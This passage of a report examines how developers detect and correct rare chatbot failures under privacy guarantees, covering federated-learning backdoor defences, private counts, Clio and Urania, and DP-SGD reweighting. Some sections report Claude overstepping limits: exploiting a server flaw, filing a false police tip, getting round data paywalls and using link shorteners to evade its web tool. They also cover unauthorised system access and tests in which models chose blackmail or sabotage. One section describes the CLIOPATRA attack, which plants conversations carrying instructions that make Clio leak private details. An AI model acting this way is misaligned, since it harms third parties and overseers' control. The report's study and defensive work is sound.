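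*BaFFLe* (2020) keeps secure aggregation, so nobody can inspect individual updates and block the bad ones. The method is instead meant to detect a backdoor after it has entered the model, so that honest participants can react. The company would then test each new version of the chatbot rather than look for the phone that sent the bad update.

### Checking updates without seeing them

Cryptography can enforce simple rules on updates that the server can't read. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) requires every phone to prove that its update is no larger than a set limit. The phone first sends a commitment for each parameter, which hides the number from the server and prevents the phone from changing it later. The phone then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden numbers obey the limit but reveals nothing else about them. The server rejects any update whose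 proof fails.

Proofs for every parameter are slow, so *RoFL* also offers spot checks. The server chooses which parameters to check only after the phones have sent their commitments. If at least 0.5 percent of the parameters in a malicious update break the limit, about 3,700 random checks reduce the chance of missing all of them to one in 100 million. The number of checks needed hardly grows with the size of the model. The table shows how many seconds one round of training took with 48 participants. The researchers estimated the two largest figures for full proofs from smaller measurements.

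| Model | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | Proof for every parameter | Spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 19,000 | 2 | 122 | 20 |
| Small photo classifier | 62,000 | 2 | 251 | 38 |
| Larger photo classifier | 273,000 | 21 | 2,216 | 131 |
| Text generator | 818,000 | 881 | 5,386 | 1,114 |

Each participant also had to send about 25 times as much data, with or without spot checks.

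A size limit on updates stops an attacker from overpowering everyone else in a single round, but it is much less effective against sustained attacks on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues simulated an attacker who took part in every round and obeyed the limit. The model mislabelled common target images less than 10 percent of the time throughout training. For rare targets, such as a 7 written in the European style, the error rate reached half after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs. Honest participants rarely hold such images, so their updates don't correct the error.

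Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a size limit can't block these attacks without also preventing the model from learning unusual but valid data. A user with the only correct warning about the heart medicine and a user with the only dangerous recommendation would send updates of similar size. The proof can't be used to tell them apart because it covers only the size of an update.

Later systems reduce the overhead. According to Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), one cheating participant can force *RoFL* to abandon a whole round, while their system, *Armadillo*, removes the cheater and continues. Armadillo needs three exchanges of messages between server and phones, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system that could do this. For a model with about 16,000 parameters, a participant spends about 15 seconds on proofs and uploads 660 kilobytes. VaultGemma has about 60,000 times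 as many parameters as that model, and the designers consider large language models out of scope.

*PINE* (2023) avoids most of the extra communication by splitting each update into random-looking shares for several separate parties, who together check the update's size. The update stays private only if at least one party refuses to pool its shares with the rest. Companies have told Lycklama and colleagues that such arrangements are hard to set up, even with an outside non-profit as the second party.

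An auditor may also want to know who took part in a given round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) considers having participants sign their updates, which keeps out impostors but reveals who contributed to each round. Its alternative is a group signature, which proves only that the signer belongs to the approved group. Some group signatures let an authority identify the signer later, but the version in this paper does not, which protects honest participants but also prevents an auditor from later identifying a harmful one.

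### Finding bugs with synthetic examples

Engineers usually start looking for a fault by reading some of the data. In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) tested a substitute for cases where nobody may read the data. They trained a generative model on it with user-level differential privacy and examined the synthetic examples the model produced.

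In their first test, a bug joined the first two words of some sentences, so a phone keyboard's language model treated "i have" as one unknown word. The researchers simulated this with posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and put the bug into 10 percent of the sentences. They trained a second model to generate only unknown words. Its most common words were programming terms such as "regex" when the data had no bug, but with the bug, seven of its top ten were pairs such as "i have" and "i am", which made the fault obvious. The keyboard model and the word generator each had an ε of 9.22, so together they have an ε of about 18 under the simplest bound.

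When the bug affected 1 percent of sentences, none of the top 20 words showed it, although about 1.4 million sentences contained it. Privacy noise was probably not the main reason. If the share of "i have" fell in proportion to the number of faulty sentences, it would make up about 0.1 percent of the generated words, too little to make the list, where the twentieth word made up 0.16 percent. A longer list might have revealed the bug. The overall rate of unknown words was not much help in detecting the bug either, since it rose only from 6.52 to 6.63 percent.

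A bug that affects only a few users is much harder to find. If ten of the 342,477 users had it, even a perfect generator would show it in only about one example in 34,000, and an engineer who read 1,000 examples would have a 3 percent chance of seeing it. Private training makes the bug even harder to find, because the generator may never learn a pattern that appears on only ten phones. Augenstein and colleagues do not establish how common a bug must be for their method to find it.

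Training the generator only on users for whom the main model works badly can make a bug's effects a larger share of the training data. The second test used a handwriting recognition app with a bug that swapped black and white on half of the phones. One generator learned from users for whom the app had high accuracy, and another from users for whom it had low accuracy. Comparing the two generators' images revealed the bug.

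This test had only 3,400 simulated users and added far too little noise for real privacy, with an ε of about 10 million. Augenstein and colleagues calculate that an app with 2 million users could achieve an ε of 1.48 for a low-accuracy group of 1.25 million people and 2.38 for the other group of 250,000. If the company in the heart-medicine case selected only the users who had reported the cold-remedy advice, it would have three users, and a generator trained to protect each user's privacy could learn almost nothing from them.

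### Counting harmful documents

An outside auditor may have permission to ask only for private statistics. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many documents in the training data recommend the dangerous remedy. Adding or removing one document changes the true count by at most 1, so the company can protect each document by publishing

noisy count = true count + Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.

The Laplace distribution peaks at zero, and its height falls by a factor of exp(ε) with each step of 1 away from the peak. Shifting the count by 1 therefore changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε), as pure DP requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, and the chance that it exceeds t in either direction is exp(−εt). The table shows the effect of this noise when the true count is ten harmful documents.

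| ε | Typical error | Range of 95 percent of results | Chance that a clean dataset gives 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7 to 13 | 0.002 percent |
| 0.1 | 14 | −20 to 40 | 18 percent |

At ε = 1, the regulator learns that there are about ten harmful documents, but at ε = 0.1, the regulator can't tell ten from none. A regulator who has a total ε of 1 and wants to ask ten different questions has the same problem, because under the simplest bound each question gets an ε of only 0.1.

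The amount of noise also depends on the privacy unit. If the guarantee protects users who may each have contributed up to ten documents, the noise must be ten times as large as when it protects single documents. A count at ε = 1 then has a typical error of 14.

Even an accurate count doesn't identify the documents, but the regulator can narrow the search by asking for a separate count for each source. If every document belongs to exactly one source, releasing all these counts weakens the privacy guarantee no more than releasing a single count, since each document affects only one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 sources and all ten harmful documents come from the same forum. At ε = 1, that forum's count will be around 10, and the chance that noise alone pushes at least one of the 999 clean sources to 10 is only about 2 percent. The regulator can then ask the company to examine the forum.

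If the ten documents come from ten different sources, the search fails. Each of those sources has a true count of 1, and noise alone will push the counts of about 180 clean sources above 1. Searching document by document fails for the same reason. If a document is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the best guess from its noisy count at ε = 1 is right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

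A count also covers only the dangers that someone thought to look for. A program that counts documents recommending the remedy would miss other dangers that a person reading the texts might notice.

### Letting auditors compute on hidden data

An audit needs noise only when the answer itself must stay private. If the aim is just to keep the auditor from reading the records, the audit can run in a secure enclave and give exact answers. An enclave is sealed hardware, like that used in Google's system for its Android keyboard. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, which can be checked from a distance through a process called remote attestation.

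*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a system in which users' devices audit the server. Before a device takes part, it uses remote attestation to check that the evidence it receives came from the right enclave. It also keeps a record of past evidence so that a malicious server can't present old evidence as new.

A regulator could use the same technique to audit data. The regulator would write a search program, the company would check that the program reveals no more than the two had agreed, and the enclave would run it on every document. Remote attestation would show both sides that nobody had altered the program. The regulator could learn the exact number of harmful documents, or even receive a list of them, without seeing the rest.

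Such an audit provides input privacy but not necessarily output privacy. A list of ten harmful documents reveals that those ten are in the data. The regulator may need that information, but the people who wrote the documents may not want it revealed. If their DP guarantee covers audits as well as the model, the enclave must add noise to its answers, and the regulator is again limited to the table of private counts.

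Zero-knowledge proofs could do a similar job without special hardware. The company would commit to its dataset and then prove a statement about it, for example that no document contains a particular sentence. The time this takes depends heavily on the statement. *RoFL*'s specialised proof that 8,192 numbers stayed within a limit took 5.5 seconds to create, while three more general designs took between 208 seconds and 4.7 hours. Searching for dangerous medical advice requires judging what a text means, perhaps by running a language model on it, and proving that judgement for millions of documents would take far longer.

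A proof also covers only the data the company committed to, so the company could clean one copy for the auditor and train on another. The auditor also needs evidence that the model was trained on the committed copy. This could be a proof of the training itself or a signed statement from the enclave that ran it.

### Auditing the privacy guarantee

"Privacy auditing" usually means testing whether a training procedure leaks more about its data than its stated ε allows. Such a test can reveal mistakes in the software, but it doesn't check for harmful content. A chatbot's training procedure could pass even if the chatbot recommended the dangerous remedy to everyone.

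Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, describe the standard method. The auditor takes a set of test records and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, an attacker who sees the model guesses which records went in. Under pure DP, the expected share of correct guesses is at most

exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)),

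which is 73 percent at ε = 1 and 88 percent at ε = 2. If the attacker gets 95 percent of a large number of records right, ε must be about 2.9 or more, and a claim of ε = 2 is false. A poor score proves much less, because a better attacker might have done well.

This method requires control over the training data. Many auditors plant unusual records that a model would be unlikely to learn any other way, while others withhold some real records. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* that both approaches take a lot of engineering work in a large system and can make the model worse.

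One auditing method does not change the training data. It tests whether a model reveals the private label of a record, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement. A second model, which can be an earlier version of the audited one, generates a plausible label for each record. An attacker then uses the audited model to try to tell the real labels from the generated ones. On advertising data and small photographs, this method detected about as much memorization as methods that change the training data. However, if the generated labels are unrealistic, the attacker can spot them without using the audited model, and the audit overstates how much the model reveals.

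Auditing is harder for outsiders, because usually only the developer can plant or withhold training records. Cebere and colleagues instead audit a finished model using some records known to be in its training data and others known not to be. These two sets may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the known training records are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, an attacker can separate them by vocabulary alone, and even a model that reveals nothing appears to leak. The researchers estimate how well the two sets can be told apart without using the model and correct for it. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, the corrected audits still detected leaks, but the method needs the two sets to be reasonably similar.

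Planted records could also help people who look for harmful behaviour. A company could plant harmless invented facts, as Noor and colleagues did with email addresses, to estimate how many examples of a drug warning the data must contain before the chatbot learns it through private training. The company would have to keep a list of the planted records, since a search of the data for suspicious texts should find them too.

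## Can developers learn from rare incidents without reading individual conversations?

The company knows about the dangerous cold-remedy advice only because three users complained. Other users may have followed the same advice without realising it was dangerous. Developers can't correct a failure until someone notices it, so privacy rules for monitoring matter before any privacy guarantee about training does.

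Some chatbot companies use a language model to read users' conversations and show staff only the topics that many conversations share. Anthropic's system, Clio, relies on informal protections, while Google's Urania has a differential privacy guarantee.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic uses Clio to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps.

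1. Summarise. A small version of Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences. Its instructions forbid personal details and all proper nouns.
2. Group. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means puts similar summaries into the same cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
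3. Describe. A larger version of Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It then writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
4. Check. Claude reads the descriptions and removes every cluster whose description still contains private information.
5. Arrange. Clio sorts the clusters, which can number thousands, under broader headings that analysts can explore.

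Tamkin and colleagues used an automated checker to test how well Clio protected privacy in 5,000 conversations. The checker found private information in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. Clio also identifies common topics well: it assigned 94 percent of 19,476 artificial conversations to the right broad category.

Clio deliberately hides rare topics by setting minimum cluster sizes. Anthropic says this prevents Clio from exposing topics that might be specific to individuals. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the minimums. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because someone could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice.

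Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains the dangerous advice about the cold remedy. A sample of a million conversations would include about ten such cases. Even if Clio accepted clusters that small, the advice could disappear in the first step, because the users asked an ordinary question about a cold and a summary of their request would leave out the chatbot's dangerous answer. If the heart medicine has a brand name, the ban on proper nouns would remove that too. The ten summaries would then probably join a large cluster about colds. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, however serious, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

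Analysts can change the question in the first step. They could ask whether the chatbot recommended anything that conflicts with the user's other medicines, but they would have to suspect this kind of failure already. Asking what the chatbot did wrong would also cover unexpected failures. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The resulting clusters exaggerate how often things go wrong, so Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable".

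### Safety work without the minimum sizes

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts and read conversations that Anthropic has flagged for breaking its rules.

Grouping conversations can reveal abuse that nobody would notice by reading them one at a time. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

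Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that check single conversations for harmful content. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate each conversation in a sample of 500,000 from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and often flagged harmless combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

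Dropping the minimum sizes would help the company only if the summaries preserved what the ten conversations have in common. The rating might not help either, because its examples of very concerning conversations involve self-harm, threats of violence and illegal activities. A polite question about a cold would probably get a low score even if the answer was dangerous.

### Urania's formal guarantee

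Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply differential privacy (DP) to a system that writes detailed descriptions. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it by having a language model write the descriptions from noisy keyword counts instead of from the conversations.

1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and converts the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters. Urania then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps the assignments secret.
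3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
5. Another model writes a title and description from the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

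A model writes the descriptions in the last step, which is post-processing, so the guarantee holds even if the model ignores its instructions. The privacy unit is one conversation, so a user with fifty conversations gets much weaker protection. Analysts also can't assume every reported topic is real, because noise sometimes lifts an empty cluster above the threshold, and Urania then describes it with random keywords.

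Clio's code isn't public, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified copy and ran both it and Urania on the same public chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The total ε covers the clustering, the cluster sizes, the keyword counts and the creation of the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91 percent |
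| 17 | 72 percent |
| 14 | 46 percent |
| 8 | 27 percent |
| 5 | 8 percent |

Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at ε = 17 and about 300 at ε = 5, where the privacy guarantee is stronger. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, it lost 11 percent of its clusters but 36 percent of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, although they could not determine which.

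A language model that compared the two systems' descriptions chose Urania's in 62 to 70 percent of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated their descriptions separately. Some of Urania's descriptions were too vague to be useful. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio placed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania placed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that the keyword list may lack a specific word such as "Russian". It would probably also lack the name of an uncommon heart medicine.

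Even if the medicine were on the list, three mentions would not stand out at the strictest setting. Each conversation can add to five keyword counts, so Urania has to add five times as much noise as it would if each could add to only one. If the conversations in a cluster contained none of the 200 keywords, noise alone would still give about 60 of them a count of three or more.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well an observer could tell from the descriptions whether the data included one sensitive medical conversation along with 99 ordinary ones. The observer scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where guessing scores 0.5. The difference is small, and the copy lacked Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, so the test is weak evidence about Clio itself.

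### How many users make a new topic visible?

Three reports are easy to miss under a standard rule for releasing private counts. Suppose a model sorts users into categories that it names itself, and each user adds one to the count of a single category. The company adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count and shows its analysts only the categories whose noisy count is above a threshold T.

If a category has only one user, it would not exist without that user. DP therefore allows it to appear with a probability of at most δ:

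P(1 + noise > T) = ½ · exp(−ε(T − 1)) ≤ δ.

The lowest threshold that satisfies this condition is

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, T is about 14. The table shows how likely a category is to appear at these values.

| Users in the category | Chance that analysts see it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0007 percent |
| 10 | 0.8 percent |
| 14 | 44 percent |
| 17 | 97 percent |
| 20 | 99.9 percent |

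An incident that three users reported would therefore almost certainly stay hidden. It would have a 50% chance of appearing if ε were about 6.6.

These values are illustrative and are not Urania's settings. Urania uses a closely related rule to build its keyword list. At the same ε and δ, that rule also gives a threshold of 14 if each conversation contributes one keyword, but 66 if each contributes five.

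The threshold doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users, so examining more conversations helps. If one user in 100,000 receives the dangerous advice, there would be about ten cases among a million users, and these would probably stay hidden. Among two million users there would be about 20, which would almost certainly appear, provided the model groups them together. Examining more conversations can't reveal a failure that has affected only three people in total.

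DP makes it much harder to discover an unknown failure than to measure a known one. The company needs the threshold only because the name of a new category can reveal something about a user. If the analysts choose the category in advance, its name reveals nothing, and they can see the noisy count whatever its size. After reading the three complaints, the safety team could ask how many users of the heart medicine had received the same advice. As with the regulator's count of harmful documents, ε = 1 would be enough to distinguish ten cases from none.

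### Planted conversations

Clio's protection depends on language models following their instructions and on each cluster containing many different people. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can undermine both. The attacker plants conversations similar enough to a target's to join its cluster. The planted conversations contain instructions that lead Clio's models to include the target's private details in the cluster's description. The minimum cluster size doesn't help, because the attacker supplies nearly all the conversations in the cluster.

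Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real ones from a public dataset. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn their medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. In larger samples, the attack remained precise but worked on fewer conversations.

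Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but argues that such an attack is impractical because an attacker would not know when a study was collecting conversations, and most planted conversations would miss the random sample. In August 2026 it published the results of a pilot in which three outside research groups had used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic had also given privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published descriptions, and they failed.

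Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They accept that an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations, but cite claims that malicious actors already do this routinely. Their experiment shows that informal protections can fail together, but not that anyone has extracted a real user's medical history from Anthropic's system.

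DP limits the effect of the target's conversation even if an attacker wrote all the others. In Urania, planted instructions also never reach the model that writes the descriptions. But at ε = 5, the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested, one conversation can still multiply the probability of a result by up to 148.

Stronger informal protection also hides more rare topics. The researchers at Imperial College linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic responded by planning to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. Outside researchers will then be even less likely to find a failure that affects only a few people.

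Google has since applied Urania to its own users' conversations under a much stricter guarantee. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. No one looked at any of the images or prompts. The researchers obtained about 800 clusters, on subjects such as social media trends and product photographs, and compared them on 21 features, such as whether users asked to remove an object. The total ε for all the statistics was at most 0.04.

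The study shows that a company can describe common uses under a very strict privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.04, three conversations together can change the probability of any result by at most about 13 percent, apart from any δ. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, as well as conversations that did not clearly fit one of their categories. Their method suits studying common trends, but three reports of a strange failure would have no visible effect on the results.

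### Incidents found one record at a time

Searches of individual records can find incidents that a summary of common topics would omit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The records came from evaluations and internal use, so they are weak evidence of how well a company can monitor its customers' conversations.

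The sensitive form was a false tip to the police about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. On 18 July 2026, it wrote to the Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene.

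The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

User privacy probably doesn't explain the delay, since these were Anthropic's own records. Anthropic also couldn't rely on a complaint, because the police didn't know about the tip until the company told them. Permission to read every record does little to help a developer find an incident until someone searches the relevant records for it.

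An earlier investigation had similar difficulties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the model did. The scan missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and staff found the fourth case only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

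Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the same four cases but no others as severe. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts, and a private release rule with a threshold of 14 would almost certainly have hidden them.

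A company could search its users' conversations in the same way, by running a model over all of them and having staff read only those it flags. Suppose ten conversations in a million contain the dangerous advice. If the model flags nine of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, staff have to read about 1,009 conversations to find the nine. Staff don't read the other 99.9 percent, so most users' privacy is protected from them, but users whose conversations are flagged lose that protection, and about 1,000 of the flagged conversations contain no dangerous advice.

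Failures are easier to investigate when users report them. A complaint form can ask for permission to read the conversation, and if the user agrees, the safety team can examine the details without searching anyone else's conversations. The team could use what the three complaints have in common to define a private count, or to write test questions and corrective examples for retraining.

### Keeping and reporting the evidence

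An investigator can search only the records that still exist. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, the transcript of the false police tip would have been gone before anyone looked for it. If a failure took 72 days to notice, the 30-day keys in Google's system for its Android keyboard would also have expired by then.

Some conversations are never available for this kind of monitoring. Some trusted organisations have "Zero Retention" agreements, which limit what Anthropic may store, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded these organisations from their research and from safety investigations. If the three heart patients had used the chatbot through a hospital with such an agreement, Clio would not have processed their conversations, whatever its settings. Anthropic would then have to rely on the hospital or the patients to report the problem.

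Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Under the Act, these include incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. If the three users had recognised the danger and not taken the remedy, the company would probably not have to report their complaints, even though those complaints would be its best chance to prevent a serious incident.

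## How can a rare failure be corrected under a privacy guarantee?

After reading the three complaints, the company knows what to fix, but adding them to the private training data would probably change very little. It could instead write new training examples, change the private algorithm to give rare records more weight, protect some records less, or remove the data behind the bad advice. Of these options, only writing new examples can leave everyone's existing guarantee unchanged, and only if the examples don't depend on the complaints.

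### New examples outside the guarantee

Suppose the company trained its chatbot with DP on users' conversations. Its staff can invent a few hundred conversations in which someone who takes the heart medicine asks about a cold and the chatbot warns against the remedy. They can then fine-tune the chatbot on these without clipping or noise. If the examples come only from public drug information, the fine-tuning is post-processing of the private model, so ε and δ for the users' conversations stay the same. The guarantee doesn't cover the new examples, so group privacy sets no minimum number of them.

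Invented examples can still contain private information. Suppose one complaint came from a pilot who takes the medicine after a rare operation. An employee removes the pilot's name and has a language model write fifty variations. If the variations keep the job and the operation, the chatbot trains on fifty versions of a story that the pilot's colleagues might recognise. Information about the pilot could also come from someone else's record. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, Alice's email to Bob mentions Bob's recovery from surgery.

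Even examples without personal details reveal something if the company wrote them because of a complaint. Someone who notices that the chatbot suddenly gives detailed warnings about one uncommon medicine can guess that a user reported a problem with it. If the company would never have written the examples without that report, then one record has raised the probability that they exist from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows when δ is small. The leak may be harmless in practice, but the company could no longer claim that its guarantee covers the person who complained.

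The company can avoid this by choosing its examples without using the complaints. It could write examples for every dangerous combination in a public list of drug interactions. It could also have testers question the private chatbot about every combination on the list and write examples wherever the answers are wrong. Synthetic data generated under DP, such as the preference pairs of Gao and Yang, would also be safe to use, but would probably leave out the rare case the company needs.

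### How widely does such training generalise?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far training on invented examples carries over to other situations. The researchers fine-tuned the model Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of synthetic conversations. They then measured how often it took the harmful option in fictional tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

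| Additional training data | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 percent |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
| More dilemmas with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 percent |

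The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the test. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each draft answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and without this revision the rate was 19 percent.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

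Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for narrow problems, such as one specific trick for getting around a model's rules. The cold-remedy advice could be a narrow problem or a symptom of a broader one, such as the chatbot recommending remedies without considering what else the user takes. If the problem is broader, training on examples about a single drug combination would stop the complaints without fixing the cause. To find out which it is, the company could keep some drug combinations out of its new examples and test the chatbot on those.

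Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as conversations. If the chatbot hasn't learned that the two drugs interact, reference articles may work better than sample answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents describing intended behaviour also affect what a model learns later. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description they had been trained on beforehand.

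None of these experiments used DP. That matters less than usual because the company would also do this fine-tuning without DP, but a chatbot pretrained with DP might have less knowledge to build on. The larger uncertainty is that the experiments tested deliberate misconduct, which may respond to training differently from a gap in medical knowledge.

### Making small groups count for more

Sometimes the information needed to correct a failure is only in private records, for instance when the failure depends on how patients describe their symptoms. The company then has to train the model on those records under the guarantee. Researchers have tried to make DP-SGD better at this by changing how it clips gradients and samples records.

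Clipping can change the direction of a group's average gradient as well as its length. Suppose a group has two examples with gradients (8, 0) and (0, 1). Their average points almost entirely along the first coordinate. Clipping them to a maximum length of 1 gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which turns the average by about 38 degrees. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) identifies this change in direction as the main cause of unequal losses between groups. It proposes scaling all gradients down by the same factor and clipping only those that exceed a much higher limit. Demelius and colleagues used this kind of modified clipping and got mixed results.

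Other methods adjust the cap during training, which can weaken the influence of rare examples. As the model learns the common examples, their gradients shrink and the method lowers the cap to match, which also shrinks the rare examples' gradients. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* illustrates this with a model that estimates an average. In its data, 60 percent of the points are near 0 and 40 percent are near 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Once the cap is tiny, every point moves the estimate by the same amount regardless of its distance, so the larger group outweighs the smaller one and the estimate ends up at 0.

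Setting a minimum for the cap prevents this collapse. On two sets of images, it raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points compared with an adaptive cap that had no minimum, and by 5 points compared with a fixed cap. Adjusting the cap weakens the privacy guarantee slightly, because the algorithm has to count how many gradients exceed it. With the paper's settings, the company could offset this by adding about half a percent more noise. The smallest class in these tests had about 600 images, so the results may not hold for failures with far fewer examples.

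*SoftAdaClip* (2025) replaces the hard cap with a smooth curve and reports smaller differences in loss between groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adjusts both the cap and how often it samples each group. It reports higher accuracy for the worst-off group than earlier private methods, with no loss of overall accuracy.

Changing only how training records are sampled can greatly narrow the accuracy gap between groups. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, made each record's chance of entering a batch inversely proportional to the size of its group. Of the 162,770 training photographs in CelebA, 1,387 show blond men, so each of these entered batches about 29 times as often as under uniform sampling. At ε between 2 and 12, this gap shrank by 40 to 60 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by about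 8 points.

The method's overall accuracy dropped sharply on a collection of species photographs with a very small minority group. Kulynych and colleagues think this is because the privacy guarantee depends on the highest sampling rate of any record. In a further comparison, where they aimed for accuracy on the worst group rather than privacy, private reweighting reached 86 percent on CelebA, compared with 82 percent for the same reweighting without privacy. On the species photographs, private reweighting reached 51 percent and the non-private version 71 percent.

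The earlier formula for k similar examples suggests why reweighting fails for very small groups. At a fixed ε, sampling three reports more often strengthens them relative to the common examples, which are sampled less often, but not relative to the noise. Reweighting therefore helps 1,387 blond men, who are numerous enough to overcome the noise but outnumbered by everyone else. Three reports would still be too weak.

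### When the group itself is private

A developer can also give some records weaker privacy so that they have more influence. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), each group gets its own cap:

cap for the group = C₀ · (1 + share of the group's gradients longer than C₀ / share of all gradients longer than C₀).

If 80 percent of a small group's gradients exceed C₀, compared with 20 percent overall, the group's cap is 5C₀. Each of its records can then change the gradient sum five times as much as a record with a cap of C₀. The method improves accuracy for the people the model served worst, but gives them weaker privacy protection than other groups. Kulynych and colleagues could not get good overall accuracy from it on most of their datasets.

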